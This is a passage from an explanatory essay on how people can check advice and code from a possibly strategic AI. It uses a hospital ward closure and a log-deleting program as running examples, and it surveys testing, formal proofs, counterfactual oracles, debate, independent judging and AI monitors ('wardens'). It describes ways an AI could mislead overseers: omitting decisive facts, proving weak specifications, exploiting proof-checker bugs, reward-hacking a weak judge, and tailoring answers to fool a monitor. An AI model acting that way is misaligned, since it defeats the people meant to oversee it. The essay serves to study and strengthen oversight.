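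In the chess game, unlike the quiz, the liars choose when to lie. They can recommend sound moves until a critical position, then suggest a subtle blunder. They can also agree with each other, so a player will be misled if she follows the majority. If she picks an adviser at random, she gets the honest one only a third of the time. But she can ask each adviser to explain what would happen next and check the explanation on the board for as many moves as she can see ahead.

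Volunteers on LessWrong have since played a few such games, called Deception Chess, with people as the advisers. A few games can't show how often the advice helps, but a larger series could, because every game has a clear result. Researchers could also vary how much time the player gets, whether she has a friend to consult, and how much stronger the advisers are. Chess would still favor the mediator in one respect, because the player can see the whole board, while the manager sees only the hospital records she thinks to ask for.

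## Code as an answer

The developer whose server is running out of space is in a similar position to the chess player. He can see all thirty lines of his program, but they don't show him the folder it will run on, where his colleague put the invoices.

A memo has an effect only if it changes what somebody believes. If the manager finds hers confusing, she will probably leave the ward as it is. A program has the same effect when it runs whether or not the developer understood it. If it deletes invoices, the computer will delete them without checking whether that makes sense, so the developer's approval may be the last time anyone considers what the program does and why.

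A strategic answerer also has less to persuade the developer of. It only has to leave him believing that a harmful program does what he asked, which he is already inclined to believe. To get the ward closed, it has to mislead the manager about beds, nurses or waiting times, and she knows a lot about some of these.

The person checking the program can read it, run it on test data, or ask for a proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. A program can pass any of these checks and still delete the invoices.

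### Reading the program

Any programmer can understand the faulty line, which selects files by age alone. If the developer reads it to find out whether the program deletes old logs, he will see that it does. He will find the fault only if he asks what else the line deletes and looks up what else people keep in that folder.

Most experiments on this kind of reading concern security flaws, mistakes that an attacker could exploit. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw.

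If each reviewer had an 80% chance of spotting each flaw, about six of the 30 should have found all seven, so the typical miss rate was probably above 20%. But a single flaw that nobody recognised would have produced the same result, and a strategic answerer needs only one such flaw.

In a later online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, then reviewed it again after a prompt. The prompt helped, but many still couldn't find the flaw unless the code made it easy to see how an attacker would use it. Reviewers may also be looking for other things. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security as a focus of their reviews. The flaws in this research were mostly accidents or standard examples, and flaws hidden on purpose are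 harder to find.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes that approval training teaches models to write programs that fail quietly, because raters penalize a crash more than a wrong result. One example is a function that tries to save data and reports "ok" even if the save fails. Parris used a program to scan 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for such patterns, and found 0.435 serious cases per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. The comparison can't establish that approval training is the cause, and some of the flagged patterns are intentional. If Parris is right, though, approval training produces these errors, and the developer's program might fail to delete half the logs and still report that it had freed the space.

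### Running the program

The developer can test his program, which the manager can't do with her rota. He copies the folder, runs the program on the copy and sees that the invoices are gone. The test takes a few minutes, doesn't require him to understand the code, and works just as well if the answerer has written two pages on why the program is safe.

But the test shows only what the program did to one folder on one day. Suppose the colleague saved the invoices on December 31 and the developer runs his test in mid-February. The invoices are less than seven weeks old, so the program deletes only logs and the test passes. He then schedules the program to run every night. On April 1, when the invoices are 91 days old, it deletes them.

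Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, distinguishes tests from proofs by the kind of claim each supports. A test supports a claim that something exists, such as a folder on which the program goes wrong, while a proof supports a claim about all folders. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a fault, and a person can easily check it, but a passed test is weak evidence about cases nobody tried.

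Nobody can test the program on every possible folder. If a folder holds 40 files, and each may be a log or something else, and old or new, there are about a million billion billion possibilities. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 38 billion years. A good tester needs only a few folders, including one with an old file that isn't a log. But to include that folder, he has to think of the same question he failed to ask when he read the program.

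Fuzzing avoids some of this difficulty. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes, so nobody has to think of the right case. However, the log program doesn't crash when it deletes the invoices. It breaks an implicit rule that a log cleaner should leave invoices alone, which the developer never stated because it seemed too obvious to mention. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns mistakes of this kind, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. ("Oracle" in the title means a test that can tell wrong behaviour from right, not an oracle AI.)

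Tests also protect less when the answerer's training has fitted it to them, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### Proving that it meets a specification

A proof can cover every possible folder at once. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively against the basic rules of logic, in practice by a computer. To prove something about a program, we describe mathematically what its instructions do, then show that the specification holds for every input. A proof checker, itself a program, tests each step.

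A proof checker applies the same test regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A human reviewer may miss a far larger share of flaws than her average when the writer knows her weak spots, but a sound checker accepts no invalid proof in either case.

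Proofs used to take too much work for everyday software. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. It now seems reasonable to ask for a proof about thirty lines of code.

The developer still has to write the specification, or at least approve it. This table lists four specifications he might consider and compares the faulty program with one that does nothing.

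| Specification | Faulty program | Program that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It never crashes | Meets it | Meets it |
| Every file that isn't a log survives | Fails | Meets it |
| Every log over ninety days old goes, and every newer file survives | Meets it | Fails |
| Every log over ninety days old goes, and every other file survives | Fails | Fails |

The third specification looks complete, but it doesn't cover old files that aren't logs. An answerer could supply a valid proof that the faulty program meets it, and the developer would still lose the invoices.

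Writing a specification can be useful even before anyone proves anything. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Python has no precise written definition, and its manual gives little detail on odd cases, but a proof has to settle them. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. A developer who has to state what happens to every file in the folder must likewise decide what happens to the ones that aren't logs.

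### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), far more than anyone could review.

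OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. The fuzz tests had looked for crashes only on the inputs the fuzzer happened to try, while Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a crash. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. The proofs concern the compiled code that the chip runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

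EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantees, which cover 239 entry points (the places where the tests feed in data) and hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. They establish that a program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error. The log program could pass, since it would delete the invoices and then exit normally.

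A proof can establish more when somebody has written down what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. However, no published standard covers which files matter on the developer's server.

Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how the amount of verified code could grow without more human effort. People define once how to generate the specifications, and machines do the rest. This works well for a property like not crashing, which nearly every program should have. But any mistake in the generator carries over to every specification it produces.

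More ambitious properties leave people with more to check. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that someone has to trust, made up of specifications and a description of how the chip behaves. At fifty lines a page, those would fill about 520 pages. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, who write for a company that verifies software, think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Keles would drop the term "formally verified software" and have people state which properties have been proved.

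### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading every line at two seconds each, forty hours a week, would take about four and a half years. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

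The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the reasons for their confidence. Experts in Lean and number theory carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

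People had to understand only a tiny part of the project. Mathlib defines the Riemann Hypothesis in a couple of lines, essentially as the claim that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known cases at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is one half. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the project, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof.

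Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also published the statement, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof existed, so Claude could not adjust it to what it could prove or to what readers would overlook. The manager never had this protection, because the answerer chose both the average and the question that average answered.

### Is it the right statement?

Most theorems lack a statement that experts have already vetted. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

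This mistake would be discovered, because a false statement has no valid proof. A true statement that is weaker than the reader supposes is more dangerous. For about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, comes with Lean code for one of its corollaries. A reader who hears that the paper comes with checked code and assumes that the main theorem was checked makes the same mistake as the manager with the seven beds.

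Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. The blog's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He or she considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

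That is good evidence against honest errors, since a slip in a definition would usually make the theorem false, as it did with Fermat's. It is much weaker against a strategic answerer that wrote both the definitions and the proof, because the answerer could have chosen a statement it could prove.

### Is the checker sound?

In 2026, as AI models got better at finding bugs, people found a burst of them in Lean's kernel (the small component that checks every proof) and in other checkers (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

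Lean's users deal with this by running several checkers, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer, and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. These checkers read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

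Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model had found the proof. This is less worrying because he published the files and commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check in an afternoon rather than trust his results. Nobody can repeat the hospital manager's judgement of a memo in the same way.

### When code is easier to mediate than prose

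Code is easier to mediate safely when the mediator can state what he wants before he sees the answer, or can try the answer out somewhere harmless. The developer can specify that every log over ninety days old is deleted and every other file survives, ask for a program with a proof that it does this, and run it on a copy of the folder. He can also have it move the files to another disk and delete them a month later, which gives his colleague time to notice that the invoices are missing. These checks don't depend on how persuasive the answerer is. He still has to define a log, and a proof cannot show whether his definition fits what his colleagues keep in the folder.

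Code is harder to mediate when nobody can write down what it should do. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can describe precisely what an engine must do, but no formula describes a good seat, and software resembles the seat more the closer it is to its users. Claude could prove that a program for drawing up the hospital's weekend rotas never gives a nurse two shifts at once. But it could prove that the surgical ward has enough staff in January only if somebody had specified how many are enough, which would require the records the manager never asked for.

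For such a task, a program has the same weaknesses as a memo but takes effect faster. If a coding agent writes and runs the rota program, the nurses may have their new shifts before anyone has read the code. A memo would be safer for the manager because other people have to carry it out, and one of them may remember what happened last January.

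## Arrangements that strengthen the mediator

The hospital shouldn't have to depend on someone happening to remember what happened in January. The manager can change what she asks, what the answerer gains from its answers, and who else reviews those answers before she signs. Some of these changes help mainly against honest errors and others mainly against strategic answers, and all have drawbacks.

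### Questions with checkable answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise people who use an oracle to prefer questions whose answers they can check independently and whose effects they can undo. For example, a manager who asks "How many patients were on the ward each Saturday last year?" can check the answer against the hospital's records, and she will find a lie as easily as an honest mistake.

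Being able to undo a decision helps only if the harm appears while she is still watching for it. A one-month trial of the closure seems to pass the second test because she can send the nurses back, but if she runs it in July, it will go well for the same reason that the summer average looked good.

A mediator who asks only questions whose answers she can check has to give up many of the questions she most wants to ask. If she can check an answer easily, she could often have found it herself. The useful exceptions are answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a rota that respects the requests of forty nurses may take days to write and an hour to check. Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case.

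The three philosophers would also limit the oracle's output to a few options. The manager might write four: leave the ward open, close it at weekends, try the closure for a month, or move half the nurses. The oracle picks one and adds no prose, so it can't flatter her or mislead her with a true average. If she would be content with any of the four, the most harm the oracle can do is to choose the least good one.

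They acknowledge that even short answers can steer people. Suppose she asks whether the staff will accept the closure, and the answer is no. If word gets round, that answer may change the outcome by convincing undecided nurses that resistance will succeed.

Short answers also make honest errors harder to catch. She could question the figure in the memo, but an answer that says only "close at weekends" leaves her nothing to ask about. Short answers therefore suit decisions where she can judge the options without the answerer's reasons, for instance by trying them.

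### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the reason for giving strategic answers. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would earn the greatest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer would get its readers to release it. If nobody ever read its answers, the oracle would have no reason to write that one, but it would also be useless. In their "counterfactual" design, people read nearly all the answers, but the oracle earns reward only for the ones they don't read.

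Suppose the manager asks how many of the ward's beds patients will need on an average January weekend.

1. The oracle writes its answer, and nobody sees it yet.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer for good, say one time in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero. Only then does the manager read the answer.
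4. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until January, counts the beds and pays the oracle according to how close it was.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true number, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule. The rule has to be "proper", which means that the oracle scores best on average by reporting the true expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the oracle thinks 16 and 20 beds are equally likely, it loses 4 points by answering 18, whichever turns out to be right. If it answers 16, it loses either nothing or 16 points, an average of 8. If it answers 7, which might get the manager's signature, it loses 125 points on average.

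For any strictly convex function g (one whose graph curves upwards), g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is also a proper scoring rule. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term that depends only on F. The oracle can't affect that term, because the rule applies only when nobody has read its answer.

The manager's signature no longer affects the oracle's reward, because she can sign only after reading the answer, and the reward is zero whenever she has read it. So the design guards directly against strategic answers. It also doesn't encourage errors that win approval, because the score is based on January's bed figures rather than anyone's opinion. An incompetent oracle will still make honest errors.

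The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits would range from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1 if the oracle's forecast stayed hidden. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The twentieth company would have made 6, so the oracle forecasts 6, but after the forecast is published the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

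They trained a small neural network on this task. Its error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have forecast 10.5, and the company would then have made exactly 10.5. The oracle would have partly caused the profit it predicted. Bengio and colleagues also wanted to prevent this in their Scientist AI.

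The hospital would also have to follow two awkward rules. After an erasure, the manager has to decide without help. She can't ask a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and forecast a world in which she reads the second one's answer. The question must also be about something that the automatic system can measure after an erasure. If she asks how much waiting times would fall after the closure, somebody has to close the ward in the erased cases too, without having read any advice, or there will be nothing to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a medical treatment will work.

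Learning is slow as well. Only the erased cases provide feedback, so with one erasure in a hundred, a thousand scored answers would take about 100,000 questions. The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward and can't tamper with the scoring. People can choose what they reward in training, but it's harder to be sure what a trained system ends up pursuing.

### A list of safe answers, one question at a time

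In the other design, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a list that its makers consider safe. For example, it might have to name the company whose shares will do best over the next week. With 26 companies on the list, the reward could be (26 − r)/25, where r is the rank of the company it named, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

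The reward must cover a single question. If it covered many, the oracle might gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Splitting a question between oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the makers believe that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check either half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The makers can prevent this by checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and ending its run before asking the second.

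This oracle does gain by making its answers come true, since naming a company may push up its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. For advice that nobody can mark right or wrong afterwards, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. The manager could do this by trying the oracle's pick from her four options in one ward and a random pick in another. She would have to run some bad trials, but she would be judging results rather than arguments.

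### Two answerers on opposite sides

None of this does much about a decisive fact that the answerer leaves out, but an opponent might bring it up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. At the hospital, one system would argue for closing the ward and the other for keeping it open, and the second would have a strong reason to mention January.

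The idea depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. It also assumes that both sides have the January records and don't collude, and that the manager can recognise a good objection.

Michael and colleagues tested debate with people in all the roles, including twelve members of New York University's debate team. The judge had to answer a question about a short story that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. For comparison, other sessions had the judge question a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter than the adviser sessions. When GPT-4 played the debaters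 and the adviser, there was no difference in accuracy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and better AI debaters. Human judges got 88% right with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. If this held in general, debate would become more useful as AI improved, unlike having a person read one memo.

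Those judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, and recruited them so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. For both studies, the first column below gives accuracy before participants heard any arguments, first for the one-adviser group and then for the debate group.

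| Experiment | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4%, 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Judges gave more right answers with two opposed advisers in every experiment, usually by about ten points. Their accuracy varied a lot, though, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the judges had to weigh one assertion against another. Verified quotations may account for much of the judges' accuracy in the two earlier experiments. The manager would probably gain more from a debate in which each claim linked to the records.

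The comparison also favors debate because the single adviser is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' judges ended up with the right answer in about 84% of the sessions in which the adviser was right and about 37% of those in which it was wrong. When a judge started out right and a wrong adviser disagreed, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time. If the 84% and 37% rates held for a better adviser, judges with one that was right 90% of the time would be right 79% of the time, compared with 70.1% with a debate. Debate would do better only if the adviser were right less than about 70% of the time.

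For everyday questions to a competent assistant, a debate that gives equal room to a wrong answer might well make the manager's decisions worse. She would want a debate when she distrusts the assistant, or when a bad answer would do far more harm than usual.

Debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in short detective stories. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, length, a logical fallacy or an early claim designed to stick in the judge's mind. The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so an untested trick would probably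 have less effect, but a strategic debater would test its tricks as well.

If both debaters use the same tricks, the effects may roughly cancel, and the verdict then has to rest on the merits of the arguments. Even a correct verdict leaves the debaters some room for influence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that they can still choose which true points to present and how to frame them.

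Debate can also help during training, before any mediator is involved. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding which solutions to reward. When the model worked alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers.

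This is encouraging evidence that a critic helps against approval-shaped errors, but the critic's objections had to be limited in length. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the objections were then sometimes too short to be clear. The judge was a program, so the right limits for a human judge are unknown.

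### Arguments too tangled to judge

An honest debater can know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error in the argument for it. Suppose the case for closing the ward consists of 200 small estimates, all plausible, and one is badly wrong. The opponent has seen many similar closures fail, so it is sure that something is wrong, but it can't find the bad estimate. If the manager checks ten estimates at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. The opponent can only tell her that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound case.

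Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. They ran into it while testing debate with human judges and debaters. For every physics question they studied, they could build a dishonest argument of this kind that looked no different from an honest one. The debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. It can keep choosing claims that would be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. Eventually it will probably have a few false claims to build on.

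Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks some number X, then claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. An opponent who could always tell which one would be able to narrow the range until it had the factors, and no known method can do that. Barnes and Christiano don't think a judge would fall for this example, since the honest side can explain why factoring is hard. They worry about cases where the judge has no such clue.

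*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that under the usual rules, a debater who can't identify the flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can use tangled arguments to force a draw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small mistakes about single steps don't change the conclusion. A staffing plan that depends on one January figure might not meet this assumption.

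A short case that the manager can go through step by step deserves more trust than a long one, even if the long one has survived a debate.

### Deciding before reading the advice

The mediator could also judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compares the usual arrangement, where a person accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation, with one where the person and the AI judge the case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Judging separately did better than AI advice in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, because people are not good enough at telling right advice from wrong.

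Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the manager and a colleague are each right 80% of the time, and the AI is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the manager and the AI agree on the right answer 72% of the time and disagree 26% of the time. The colleague settles four-fifths of those disagreements correctly, so the final answer is right about 93% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone. This takes the colleague's time in about a quarter of the cases.

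It also protects against persuasion, since neither person reads the AI's arguments. But a strategic AI that gives a wrong answer still succeeds if the manager makes the same mistake, or if she is right and the colleague is wrong. With these numbers, that happens 36% of the time (20% plus 16%). The AI could also save its wrong answers for questions that people usually get wrong, such as how quickly a ward can reopen. The method works only for questions with a short list of possible answers, and the manager loses whatever she might have learned from the AI's reasons.

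Carro and colleagues found something similar when several people judged the same debate. Weighting votes by how confident each person felt raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in their study. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. Among AI judges, discussion sometimes did harm. When every judge was a copy of the same model, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while in panels of different models they gave up wrong answers more often. A hospital committee could apply both findings by voting before it talks and including the head nurse of the ward.

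### An AI as second reader

Colleagues are busy, and a second AI reader costs a few cents. To measure how much such a reader might catch, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some errors were false or altered statements, and others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

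The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors at about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

Even so, the systems shared many weaknesses. Litvak's results table lists nine general-purpose configurations, each of which missed between 29 and 64 of the hundred errors. If their misses had been independent, it would be surprising if all nine had missed even one error in common. They all missed the same nine errors.

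The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and reported everything they measured, and no system flagged either omission. The missing January figure is the same kind of flaw. A second reader who sees only the memo has nothing to compare it with, so an answerer trying to get past both the manager and her AI reader should leave things out. Litvak also cites a benchmark in which models did badly at spotting deletions from a document even when they had both versions.

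Before showing the second AI the memo, the manager could ask it what a memo on closing a ward ought to contain, then look for the gaps herself. The list would surely include monthly bed numbers.

The mediator would also have to deal with false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 on each, and at most a minority concerned planted errors. Some of the rest may have been right, because the papers had flaws of their own, but a person has to read them all to find out.

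In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in code review. They collected 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, and could run their own tests.

More effort helped. The strongest of the three, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, but no model did better than 45% at any setting. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted about 91% of the right changes. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. By the filter formula, these rates mean that a reviewer as good as the best one would reduce that share to about 9%, at an average cost of less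 than ten cents a review.

The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked something that the original request didn't require. But these were ordinary mistakes that nobody had designed to get past a reviewer. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which an AI judge looking for deliberately harmful security changes was right only 55.4% of the time.

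### A warning during the conversation

A second AI can also watch the conversation and advise the person as it happens. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, call such a system a warden. It reads what the person and the adviser write, but not the adviser's private reasoning. It can send the person a message that the adviser doesn't see, but it can't block anything.

An experiment with 120 people covered four decisions: whom to hire, which folders to open to a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. Half of each person's advisers were honest. The others had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with a high broker's fee. Advisers with a hidden aim got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden, and 30.4% of the time when a warden, a weaker model than the adviser, was watching them.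 Weak wardens also helped in a much larger set of simulated conversations. This matters because people may have doubts about the best adviser available, and only weaker models may be left to watch it.

The warden also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. If one adviser in ten had a hidden aim, then in every hundred decisions the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad ones and stop people from taking good advice in about 7.7. It would be worth having if a manipulated decision did more than about twice as much harm as a missed piece of good advice. If the two did equal harm, the warden would be worth having only if at least a fifth of advisers had a hidden aim.

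The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the improvement may have been due to chance. The warden also tended to mistake honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. The dishonest advisers had instructions to persuade the person, not the warden. An adviser that knew about the warden could tailor its answers to persuade both.

Turning down good advice was not always a real loss. When the warden made people suspicious of an honest coding agent that asked for access to a folder, they usually offered to upload the particular files it needed, or to paste in the text, instead of refusing outright. The manager could respond similarly to a warning about the ward, by closing five beds instead of twenty.
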